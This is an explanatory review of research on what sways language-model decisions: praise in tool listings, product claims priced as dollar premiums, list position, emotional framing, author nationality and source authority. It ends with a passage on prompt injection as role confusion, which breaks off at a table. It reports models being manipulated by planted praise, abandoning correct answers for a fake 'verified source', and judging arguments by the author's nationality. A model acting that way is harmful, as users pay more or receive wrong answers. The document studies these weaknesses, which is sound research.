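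The direction of the position bias can also change between tests of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two neutral tool listings 79% of the time in Wang's experiment. In Buecheler and colleagues' shopping test, it tended to choose the first of two identical products. The two tests differ in format, temperature and task, so a developer can't measure the bias once and correct for it everywhere.

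### What a claim is worth in money

A choice rate can't go above 100%, so it can't be used to compare claims that are strong enough to reach that limit. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this problem with a four-step method that raises the favoured product's price until the model stops choosing it.

1. Take two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them.
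2. Ask the model many times which product it would recommend. Each product carries the sentence in half of the trials, and the product with the sentence comes first in half of them.
3. Raise the price of the product with the sentence by 2% and ask again, then do the same at 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%.
4. Find the price increase at which the model picks that product only half the time.

This increase is the sentence's price-equivalent. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence when it costs a fraction g more than the other, then:

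price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

For example, suppose two products cost $100 each and one has an added claim. With invented numbers, a model picks the product with the claim in 100% of trials at that price, 70% when its price rises to $108 and 40% at $112. If the share falls steadily between $108 and $112, it reaches 50% two-thirds of the way, so the price-equivalent is 8 + (2/3 × 4), or about 10.7%. The claim offsets a price difference of about $10.70, which the customer would pay without knowing why the model recommended that product.

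The main tests used six pairs of headphones and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 144 answers at each price. The table's last column converts the price-equivalent to dollars for a $100 product.

| Sentence on the product | Picked at equal price | Price-equivalent | On a $100 product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% | $1.60 |
| Has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | $2.00 |
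| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | $12.90 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 100% | 19.8% | $19.80 |
| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | $21.40 |

When prices were equal, a serial number swayed choices as much as an expert recommendation, but it only broke the tie. GPT-4o stopped choosing the product with the serial number once it cost about 2% more. Six conditions in the study won at least 95% of choices at equal price, and their effects were equivalent to price differences ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%.

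The 43-point effect of praise in the tool experiments comes from pairs of otherwise equivalent tools, where a small influence can decide the choice. Praise might not sway the choice as often if the other tool were cheaper or visibly better.

A claim that wins more often at equal price can still have a smaller price-equivalent. At equal price, GPT-4o picked headphones described as kept by "9 out of 10 buyers" over headphones described as returned by 1 out of 10 in 72% of trials, compared with 95% for limited stock. But the price-equivalent of the "keep" wording was 22.3%, about 14 times that of limited stock.

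The percentages are rough. Values for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.0% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and rewording the question to the model moved the values for strong claims by up to about 8 percentage points. But the broad pattern held for coffee machines, with 15.0% for the 10,000-customer claim and 1.5% for limited stock. The added length of the description explains little of the effect, since the 10,000-customer claim was still worth 10.6% on headphones when compared with a neutral sentence of similar length.

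### Comparing prices across models

A price-equivalent depends on how strongly a claim attracts a model and on how much the model cares about price. Buecheler and colleagues express this with a simple model of choice:

S(g) = F(δ − λg)

Here δ is the effect of the claim, λ is the sensitivity to price, and F is an increasing function that converts δ − λg into a probability, with F(0) = 1/2. The share is one half when δ = λg, so the price-equivalent of the claim is δ/λ. Suppose δ = 2 for two models and F is the standard logistic function. Both models then pick the product 88% of the time at equal price. If λ is 0.2 per percentage point of price for the first model and 1 for the second, the claim offsets a price gap of 10% for the first and 2% for the second.

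To measure each model's sensitivity to price, the researchers also offered it two identical products with no claims, one priced 10% higher. The last column of the table shows how often the model recommended the more expensive one. The other columns show price-equivalents for headphones. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | 10,000 customers | Audio experts | "Keep" over "return" | Picked the pricier identical product |
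|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110% | 1.9% | over 110% | 44% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0% |

Nova Micro's huge values are a poor measure of how easily claims sway it. It picked the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time, so no price increase in the test could offset the claim.

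The expert claim evidently influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than GPT-4o. When prices were equal, Claude chose the product with the claim in 75% of trials, compared with 100% for GPT-4o. Buecheler and colleagues attribute the claim's low value for Claude to a steep response to price, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o responded to price at least as steeply and the claim's value for it was still 19.8%. Claude also avoided products with few left in stock, picking them only 19% of the time.

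The same method can express the effect of list position as a price difference. With no claims on either product, being listed first had the same effect as a price advantage of 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro. In the models that respond to price, the order bias is strong when nothing else separates the options and disappears when there is a modest reason to choose one.

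### Are agents more easily swayed than people?

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in a simulated online shop. Their software, ABxLab, changes web pages before the agent sees them. The agent opened two product pages and put one product in the cart. Some pages had an extra line under the product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers used 10 such lines and 50 pairs of products, and gave the same choices to 30 people.

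The added lines made people 9.9 points more likely to choose a product, on average. The effect was 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 31.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.7 for GPT-4o and 13.4 for GPT-5. But nine of the 17 models had a smaller average effect than people did, including o3 at 7.7 points and Llama 4 Maverick at 1.4. The results for the added lines therefore don't support Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured.

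The claim holds better for the overall measure, which averages the effects of the added line, the order, the rating and the price. People scored about 7 on this measure, and the models scored between 13 and 31. But much of the gap comes from ratings and prices. A higher rating made o4-mini choose a product more often by 81.2 points, compared with 5.0 points for people. An agent that buys the better-rated product when its user has expressed no preference isn't obviously making a mistake.

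When the products had the same rating and price, the added lines had much larger effects, rising to 53.3 points for GPT-5 and 48.4 for o3. This fits the headphone results, where weak claims decided the choice only when nothing else did. The matched version wasn't tested on people, so the 9.9 points measured for people can't be compared with those figures.

The ten lines also include more than praise and popularity claims. The most effective was a claim that the product-review site Wirecutter had made the item its top pick, but the second most effective, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", is a real saving. Expert endorsements had almost no effect when the agent was told that its user didn't trust them, and they decided almost every choice when it was told that the user valued them.

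A game with a known best answer makes it easier to see when following a cue leads to a worse result. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, adapted such a game from research on people. A player chooses among baskets that contain different numbers of prizes, and pays to reveal the contents before choosing. A nudge changes how the game presents a basket, such as by labelling it the default, but leaves every option open.

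People took the default basket 51% of the time when it had no label and 88% when it had one. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the labelled basket every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate. Following the label was a good policy here because the default was the basket with the most prizes, and accepting it avoided the charge for revealing the others. GPT-4o earned about 180 points per game with the label and 163 without it, while people earned 175 with it.

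For suggestions at the start, the game picked a basket at random and revealed only the largest number of any one prize in it. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. GPT-4o matched people's earnings of about 171 points without suggestions but earned at least 12 points less with them. The models' greater readiness to follow cues helped them when the cue was informative but hurt them with these random suggestions.

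Some results don't fit the paper's title. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched to it less often than people did. All eight models are old (o3-mini is the newest from OpenAI), so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

### Is it a mistake to follow a best-seller claim?

A best-seller claim can be good evidence, because a product that 10,000 people chose is probably not terrible. Buecheler and colleagues stipulate that every claim in their test is true. Neither the model nor most human shoppers can verify the claim.

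Some of GPT-4o's behaviour looks like a sensible use of evidence. On coffee machines, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% of the price, while one from audio experts was worth 1.9%. On headphones, the claim "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth only 1.3%. Both products in the sample prompt already have 4,400 ratings, so a claim of 1,000 customers adds little information, whereas 10,000 might add more. The 10,000-customer claim also calls the product a best-seller, so the number may not explain the difference.

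A cleaner test changes the wording but keeps the facts the same. The format of a number had almost no effect on GPT-4o, as the previous section described. But although "9 out of 10 buyers keep them" and "1 out of 10 returns them" mean the same thing, GPT-4o accepted a price 22.3% higher for headphones described the first way. For coffee machines, the premium was more than 26%.

GPT-4o's choice is partly defensible on Sher and McKenzie's account, because a seller who chooses to mention returns may be hinting at a problem. But it is hard to see why that hint should outweigh a true statement that 10,000 customers chose the product, which GPT-4o valued at 12.9%. On this evidence, GPT-4o made a mistake that was expensive for the customer.

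In other models, the two kinds of influence can occur separately, and no wording is neutral for every model. For Llama 3.3 70B, popularity and expert claims were worth 13% to 14% and the "keep" wording was worth nothing, roughly as one would expect from a reader who treats claims as evidence and ignores their phrasing. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the "keep" wording was worth more than either claim, at 7.6%, though the interval runs from 1.2% to 14.5%. The "keep" wording had no effect on Jev, but at equal price it picked the product rated "4.8 out of 5" over the one rated "9.6 out of 10" in only 21% of trials, even though the ratings are equivalent.

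Following the praise in tool listings is harder to justify than following a sales figure. Nothing justifies nano's choice of a tool that can send to only 3 recipients when the newsletter had to go to 120.

### The incentive to praise

Wang uses a simple game to explain why sellers will praise their tools even if praise does nothing for users. Suppose two providers offer equivalent tools and each gets 50 of every 100 requests. Praise multiplied the odds that nano would pick a tool by about 23, so if only one provider adds praise, it should get 23/24 of the requests, or about 96, and the other about 4.

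Both providers therefore add praise, and each gets 50 requests again but now bears the cost of writing it. If one stopped while the other continued, it would lose 46 of its 50 requests, so praising is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 92% of the value of those 50 requests. With mini's lower multiplier of about 10, the threshold is 82%. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each provider's best move leaves both worse off than if neither had praised.

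The multipliers come from a choice between two tools and depend heavily on position. For nano, praise multiplied the odds by about 5 for a tool in first place and 130 for one in second, so the thresholds are illustrations, not forecasts for a real registry. Real listings may already benefit from praise. When Wang tested Brave Search's registry description against a listing for DuckDuckGo, GPT-5.4-mini picked Brave in about 97% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50%, but the tools also differed in brand and function.

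Once nearly every provider writes "world-class", the phrase carries almost no information. An agent that still favours listings with the phrase penalises the few providers with plain descriptions.

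## Does the emotional tone of a text change a model's decisions?

Emotional text can change a model's decisions, but most of the measured effects are small or vary from one model to another. A change is easier to justify when the emotion is relevant to the decision. If an agent comparing two accounting programs reads a glowing review of one, the reviewer's enthusiasm may be weak evidence of quality, like the praise in tool listings. An upsetting account of a car crash is no evidence about either program, so a different recommendation after reading it would be hard to defend.

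### Traumatic stories before a shopping task

In a 2025 experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, which Franklin and colleagues summarise, shopping agents read traumatic, anxiety-inducing stories unrelated to their task, then chose groceries within a budget. The nutritional quality of their baskets reliably fell, with large effect sizes across models and budgets.

Franklin and colleagues describe the experiment in one sentence and don't report how far the scores fell or how the experimenters scored a basket. "Large" may therefore mean less than it seems. An effect size usually expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 or more is large. But a model often gives nearly the same answer every time, so the standard deviation is small. Suppose baskets average 70 points out of 100 without the story and 69 with it, and the standard deviation is 1 point. The effect size is then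 1.0, although the diet is hardly worse.

The result also depends on what the comparison agents read. If they read nothing, the poorer baskets could come from the story's length or from distraction. A dull text of the same length, such as committee minutes, would rule out length and make distraction less likely. It would not separate emotion from topic, because a story about a war may also mention hunger and shortages. Separating the two requires a calm account of the same events. Franklin and colleagues mention no such controls, so their summary can't establish that anxiety caused the change.

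Even with good controls, the agent might choose a less nutritious basket because it treats the story as information about the person it is shopping for, not because its judgment has lapsed. Plenty of human writing describes distressed people who turn to comfort food. An experimenter could check this by telling the agent that the groceries are for a recipient unconnected with the story, such as a school kitchen.

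A separate paper by Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety that GPT-4 reported. Mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to the starting level. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the contents of a shopping basket, because a model that continues a distressing text will tend to give distressed answers about itself.

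An older experiment comes closer to measuring decisions. *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (Coda-Forno et al., 2023) found that anxiety-inducing prompts made GPT-3.5 try out more options in a game of repeated choices. The model also gave more biased answers on matters such as race and age after these prompts than after happy ones. This comparison can't show whether anxiety raised the bias or happiness lowered it.

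### An emotional scene before a gambling game

A more recent paper, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found no average effect of emotion on decisions. It used the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, but penalties in those decks make the player lose money in the long run. Each card from decks C and D pays only $50, but the player gains money in the long run. The score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B.

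Before the game, each model wrote a short scene meant to evoke a particular emotion without naming it, and the scene then stayed in the model's context. The researchers tested four small open models, with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters, in three agent designs that differ in how the agent reasons and what it remembers between rounds. They chose these four from six candidates because these models could separate anger from sadness when they rated the pleasantness and intensity of their own scenes.

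In most combinations of model and design, emotion made no statistically significant difference to the score. Ho and colleagues contrast this with a 2008 study by De Vries, Holland and Witteman, in which people's mood affected how quickly they improved at the game. But with 18 runs per condition, a standard test would reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in any one combination.

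Anger did affect how quickly some models settled on one deck, but in opposite directions. In the simplest agent design, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle about 11 rounds earlier, while GPT-oss-20b took longer. The Qwen result is unlikely to be chance, because its p-value of 0.0003 is below the 0.0014 that a strict correction would require for 36 comparisons (four models, three designs and three measures). Yet settling early didn't reliably lead to worse choices in the next stage of the game. In a design with a running memory of lessons learned, GPT-oss-20b recovered less well from a bad start in the angry condition than in the neutral one, but the other models showed no significant effect on recovery.

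These results don't refute the shopping experiment, because the tasks differ in ways that probably matter. The gambling agent sees its gains and losses after every draw, so what it learns about the decks soon outweighs the scene's effect. The grocery shopper gets no such feedback, and many different baskets fit the same budget. In the earlier arithmetic and gambling tests, wording also influenced models less when they could work out the answer.

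### Polite, rude and emotional requests

Researchers have more often varied the tone of the user's own request, for example by putting a polite or rude opening before an exam question. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) reports that politeness had a significant effect on GPT-4o's accuracy in a preliminary test of five politeness levels. The test had only 50 questions, so each one was worth 2 percentage points of accuracy.

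The same paper describes an earlier test of GPT-4 with eight prompts, ranked from rudest to most polite. Accuracy was 76.5% with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the most polite. The lowest and highest scores, 73.9% and 79.1%, came from adjacent prompts, the third and fourth. The exact wording of each prompt probably mattered more than its politeness, since accuracy should change more smoothly along the ranking if politeness were responsible.

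A larger set of questions produced almost no difference between two friendly tones. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o was asked 570 questions ten times in each tone. It averaged 88.6% correct with sycophantic prompts and 88.5% with very polite ones. That gap is about one question, which is smaller than the differences between individual runs in the same tone.

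Rude prompts may slightly reduce accuracy. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports that accuracy was lower with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons across three models. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that result if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because the same answers to very rude prompts are compared with both the neutral and the very polite results. Few of the individual differences were statistically significant, and none were for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

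Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead did best with a threatening tone in *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title. The paper suggests, as a conjecture, that the threat led the model to put more effort into the question.

Adding an emotional sentence to a prompt also has mixed results. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), fixed emotional openings had little effect on arithmetic and medical multiple-choice questions. Results varied more on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, where emotion is more likely to be relevant. The average change was close to zero partly because small gains on some tasks and models cancelled small losses on others.

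Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel and Liang (2026) tested prompts that expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity. Positive prompts made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic. An agent with a cheerful manager might therefore make fewer calculation errors but criticise the manager's favourite program too little.

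Newer models also change how they present medical advice when a patient is anxious. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* examines how three models advised patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery that may burst. Some feared a rupture and others feared the treatment. The table shows how often the answers had certain features.

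| Feature of the answer | Patient fears treatment | Patient fears rupture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 cites a guideline | 38% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 cites a guideline | 48% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 opens with empathy | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro opens with empathy | 40% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro starts with its recommendation | 30% | 4.5% |

The same fear made Claude less likely to open with sympathy and Gemini more likely to. These are differences in presentation, and some may be appropriate, since a doctor should consider a patient's fears when giving advice. A car crash mentioned before a software comparison has no such relevance.

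### What survives a summary

An emotional text can also affect an agent that never sees it, if another model summarises it first. Acerbi and Stubbersfield studied this in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), using a version of the telephone game. They asked ChatGPT to shorten a text, then gave it the result with the same request, for three rounds in all. They ran five chains for each experiment, using stories and other texts from earlier research on people.

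ChatGPT kept some kinds of content more than others, as people had. The researchers modelled the proportion of material kept, so their estimates are roughly in percentage points.

| Material that ChatGPT kept more often | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 points |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
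| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 points |

When retelling stories, ChatGPT also tended to resolve ambiguous events negatively. In one story, a man takes an old woman's bag, which could mean he is helping her or robbing her. Resolving such ambiguity goes beyond selecting details from the story, because it gives the next reader a claim that the original text didn't make.

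The preference for threats is easier to defend, because the text was a consumer report about a product, such as running shoes, that a friend in the scenario wanted to buy. A warning that the strap can sprain an ankle is more useful to that friend than a remark that the fabric may smell.

A small preference for negative details could grow along a chain of summaries. Suppose a report has equal numbers of negative and positive details, and each summary keeps 40% of the negative ones and 30% of the positive ones. After one summary there are 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3, negative details for each positive one. After three there are (0.4/0.3)³, or about 2.4. In the experiments, however, most of the change came in the first summary and later versions were fairly stable, so repeated summaries may add little to the tilt.

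Later work supports the idea that a text's emotional tone persists when a model retells it, but not that the tone becomes more negative. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT retell 116 short stories, three times each, and asked 531 people to rate the results. The stories ranged from happy to sad, and their emotional ratings stayed very stable across retellings.

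The two findings are compatible because Breithaupt and colleagues' stories each had one intended mood, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield's texts contained competing material, some of which ChatGPT could keep while dropping the rest. An agent that relies on summaries will probably get a gloomy one from a uniformly gloomy report. If the report is mixed, the summary may be gloomier than the original.

Both teams used early versions of ChatGPT. Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought it plausible that later models would have the same preferences, since those are also trained on human writing, but they didn't test any. They also used only one wording of the request, so a user who asks for a balanced summary might get a different selection.

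### Emotion concepts inside a model

Anthropic researchers have found a mechanism by which emotional text could affect a model's choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

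These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. Changing only the painkiller dose in a user's message, from a safe amount to a dangerous one, changed the activity along the emotion vectors.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64. They rated each activity using Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their results. They then added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose that activity about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile"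 one.

This is good evidence that emotion concepts can change a model's stated preferences. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, because the researchers added the vectors directly and at considerable strength. A sad web page may activate them much more weakly.

The vectors were also applied to the options themselves, which is more like giving an option a glowing review than telling an unrelated story beforehand. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, and found no persistent activity amounting to a lasting mood. The model can draw on earlier parts of its context, so a traumatic story could influence a later shopping list. But the model may make little use of an emotion that has no bearing on the list, which would fit the weak average effects in the gambling game.

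Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything. A model that predicts human writing needs some way to represent grief, because a grieving character speaks and acts differently from a cheerful one. The researchers built their vectors from stories about such characters, and they note that the same method could extract concepts such as hunger or physical soreness. A hunger vector would show that the model represents hunger and perhaps uses the concept to choose its words, but it would not show that the model feels hungry.

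## Does it matter who appears to have written the text?

Naming an author can change how a model judges a text even when the text itself stays the same. The effect is small on most topics and very large on a few. An author's identity is often useful information, unlike an upsetting story placed before an unrelated task. For example, a tax office is a better source on tax rates than an anonymous forum user, and a writer who falsely claims to be the tax office takes advantage of that.

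### One set of statements, ten attributions

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. For each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates, media freedom and Taiwan's sovereignty, each model wrote 50 short statements saying which position is right. All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 1, given here as percentages, and briefly explained each rating.

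Four models each rated 4,800 statements ten times, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Only the stated author changed between the ten versions of each request. One version named no author. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name and country. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in November 2025. The detailed figures below come from the preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, which has the same design and main conclusion.

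When no author was named, the models' average agreement with the statements generally exceeded 90%. That is unsurprising, since they were rating positions that they or similar models had just judged correct. The clearest exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2's statements was only 56%.

Agreement fell when the request named "a person from China" as the author. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest overall fall, at 6.18 percentage points compared with no named author. (The preprint reports these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points.) The table shows the falls for the three topics in politics and international relations: Taiwan's sovereignty, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza.

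| Model | Fall in agreement, "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.43 points |
| Grok 2 | 14.22 points |
| Mistral Large | 4.51 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.64 points |

Mistral's fall is not statistically significant, even though o3-mini's smaller one is, probably because the test compares the ranks of the ratings, not their averages. A few very low ratings can pull down an average without changing many ranks.

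The three international politics topics account for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall of 6.18 points. The average fall on them was 24.43 points, and they make up an eighth of the 24 topics, so they contribute about 3.1 points. The average fall on the other 21 topics was about 3.6 points, and Germani and Spitale saw no bias against Chinese authors on the environmental ones.

### The Taiwan statement

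One of Grok 2's statements argued that Taiwan should be recognised as a sovereign state because it is a democracy and its people have the right to decide. When the request attributed this statement to "a person", DeepSeek rated its agreement at 85%, explaining that the argument was coherent but neglected the complexities of the One-China policy, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China.

When the request attributed the same statement to "a person from China", DeepSeek rated it 0%. It rejected the statement for departing from the One-China principle, reasoning in part that a Chinese person would be expected to support that principle. Its explanation no longer addressed the quality of the argument. The preprint describes similar reversals on other topics.

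| Statement | Rated by | "A person" | Named nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign state | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Support for Ukraine, condemnation of Russia | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) |
| The press should be independent | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (United States) |

Germani and Spitale chose these cases as illustrations, and each figure is a single rating, so the averages are better evidence of the effect's typical size. Naming a Chinese author lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 23.19 points on Ukraine and raised it by 1.17 on Gaza. The average fall across the three topics was 24.43 points, which implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan if the topics count equally. The drop from 85% to 0% is therefore an extreme case, but agreement also fell substantially on average.

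Several results contradict this pattern. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed more when the author was Chinese and less when the author was American, though each change was under 2 points. On healthcare, the bias was against American authors and was strongest in Grok 2. And o3-mini agreed least when the request named no author.

The models also reacted very slightly to texts attributed to a language model. Agreement fell by 0.85 points in Mistral, 0.53 in DeepSeek and 0.34 in Grok 2, and rose by 0.6 in o3-mini. Spitale calls this a built-in distrust of machine-generated content in the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. That is a strong description of changes smaller than one point, especially since Mistral, DeepSeek and Grok 2 also agreed slightly less when the author was "a person".

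### Prejudice or a change of perspective

Germani and Spitale suggest that a model attributes a government's position to an author from that country, then evaluates the statement from that position instead of on its merits. They don't think the models are hostile to Chinese people. They also say developers' later training may have rewarded models for repeating official views on sensitive subjects.

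The idea of an expected position fits most of the results. The large falls in agreement come where the statement contradicts the position the model associates with the author's country, and the American healthcare case shows the same pattern without involving China. The idea also suggests that DeepSeek partly answered a different question from the one it was given. It was asked to rate its own agreement, but its explanations address whether such an author would make that statement.

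The experiment can't separate this explanation from plain prejudice, because the statements were the models' own preferred positions and few would have defended Beijing's view of Taiwan. If DeepSeek rates a statement by how well it fits the position it expects the author to hold, attributing a defence of Beijing's view to a Chinese author should raise the rating. If it marks down Chinese authors whatever they say, the rating should fall.

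The change is a mistake on either explanation, because an author's nationality has no bearing on whether Taiwan should be a state. If anything, a reader might give more weight to someone who argues against their own government's position, since that person probably has less to gain from it.

### Which sources models prefer

A source's identity is more relevant when two sources contradict each other about a fact. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose the correct value. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training.

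The researchers asked each question with and without named sources, and in both orders. The preference for a source is the change in the probability of its answer:

preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

The sources were invented too, so a model could respond only to their type. Across the models, government agencies ranked above newspapers, which ranked above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, but an academic title had only a weak effect.

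Repetition reversed this ranking. When the prompt contained the social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model preferred the social media version. The average shift was 30 points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Naming two different users above a single table shifted the preference by only 6 points. A sensible reader would give more weight to the two users than to the repeated table, because a second independent source adds evidence.

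Asking a model which source it trusts doesn't reliably show which one it will favour. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which source was more credible in each of 15 pairs of source types. In 38 of the 195 cases, the model called one source more credible but favoured the other when it had to settle a conflict between them. The models were fairly small or old and had to answer immediately, so a current reasoning model might do better.

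Models can also strongly prefer some real organisations over others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that a model's preference for a source sometimes completely overrode the content. These preferences varied with the model and the situation, and simple instructions often failed to remove them.

### Claims of verification and expertise

A writer can also claim authority without naming anyone. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions, attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 44.7% (GPT-5.4) and 87.5% (Grok-4.20) of the answers that the model had got right without it. The rate was only 0.6% for the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the scoring software could read only about 77% of that model's answers.

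The five open models changed the fewest answers when the note was worded as a tentative suggestion, and the most when it was worded as a claim of verification. Every version named the same wrong answer, so the difference must come from how authoritative the note sounded.

The researchers also tested a note in which the user claimed to be a domain expert and said they were "pretty sure" of the wrong answer. The table shows how much each note raised the share of wrong answers in five of the models.

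| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 points | +20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 points | +15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

Kumar and Chopra point out that developers now train models not to give in to users, but that this training may not reduce the models' deference to sources. The results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 fit this explanation well. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because "pretty sure" is a weaker claim than "verified", and the same paper shows that weaker claims have less effect. The two notes differed less in effect in the other three models, two of which are from the OLMo family.

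Kumar and Chopra tested whether the two kinds of deference also differ inside a model, using a method similar to the one behind the emotion vectors. They averaged a model's activations with and without a source's endorsement, took the difference, and removed that component while the model answered. They did the same for a user's endorsement. In three open models, removing the source component reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user component reduced it by at most 11.

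The source and user components are not fully separate, though. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source component also reduced agreement with wrong users by 37 points, slightly more than the 34-point drop from removing the user component.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found that models followed an endorsed answer more often as the endorser's stated expertise rose. This improved their accuracy when the endorsement was correct, but when it was wrong, the models changed their answers more often and became more confident in their errors.

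Academic titles had a weak effect in *Whose Facts Win?*, perhaps because the task was different. A doctor who endorses an answer to a medical question has relevant expertise, but a professor has no special knowledge of when an invented stranger was born, so the models may have been right to ignore the title.

### How a model infers who is speaking

In all these experiments, the prompt identifies the source. A model also has to work out who wrote each part of its context, which reaches it as one stream of text. Developers use software that puts labels called role tags around each part. The usual roles are the system (standing instructions from the company that runs the model), the user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and the output of tools such as a web browser. The tags are meant to set how much authority each part has. A model should follow the user's requests but treat a web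 page only as information.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether models keep track of these labels. They built probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations for a token to estimate which role the model assigns to it.

To train such a probe, the researchers took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in each of the five tags in turn. The words were identical in every version, so the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag nearly always sounds like a user as well, so a probe trained on them could learn the style and ignore the tag.

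They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b, and measured how strongly its reasoning registered as reasoning.

| Tags around the model's reasoning | Average probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags | 85% |

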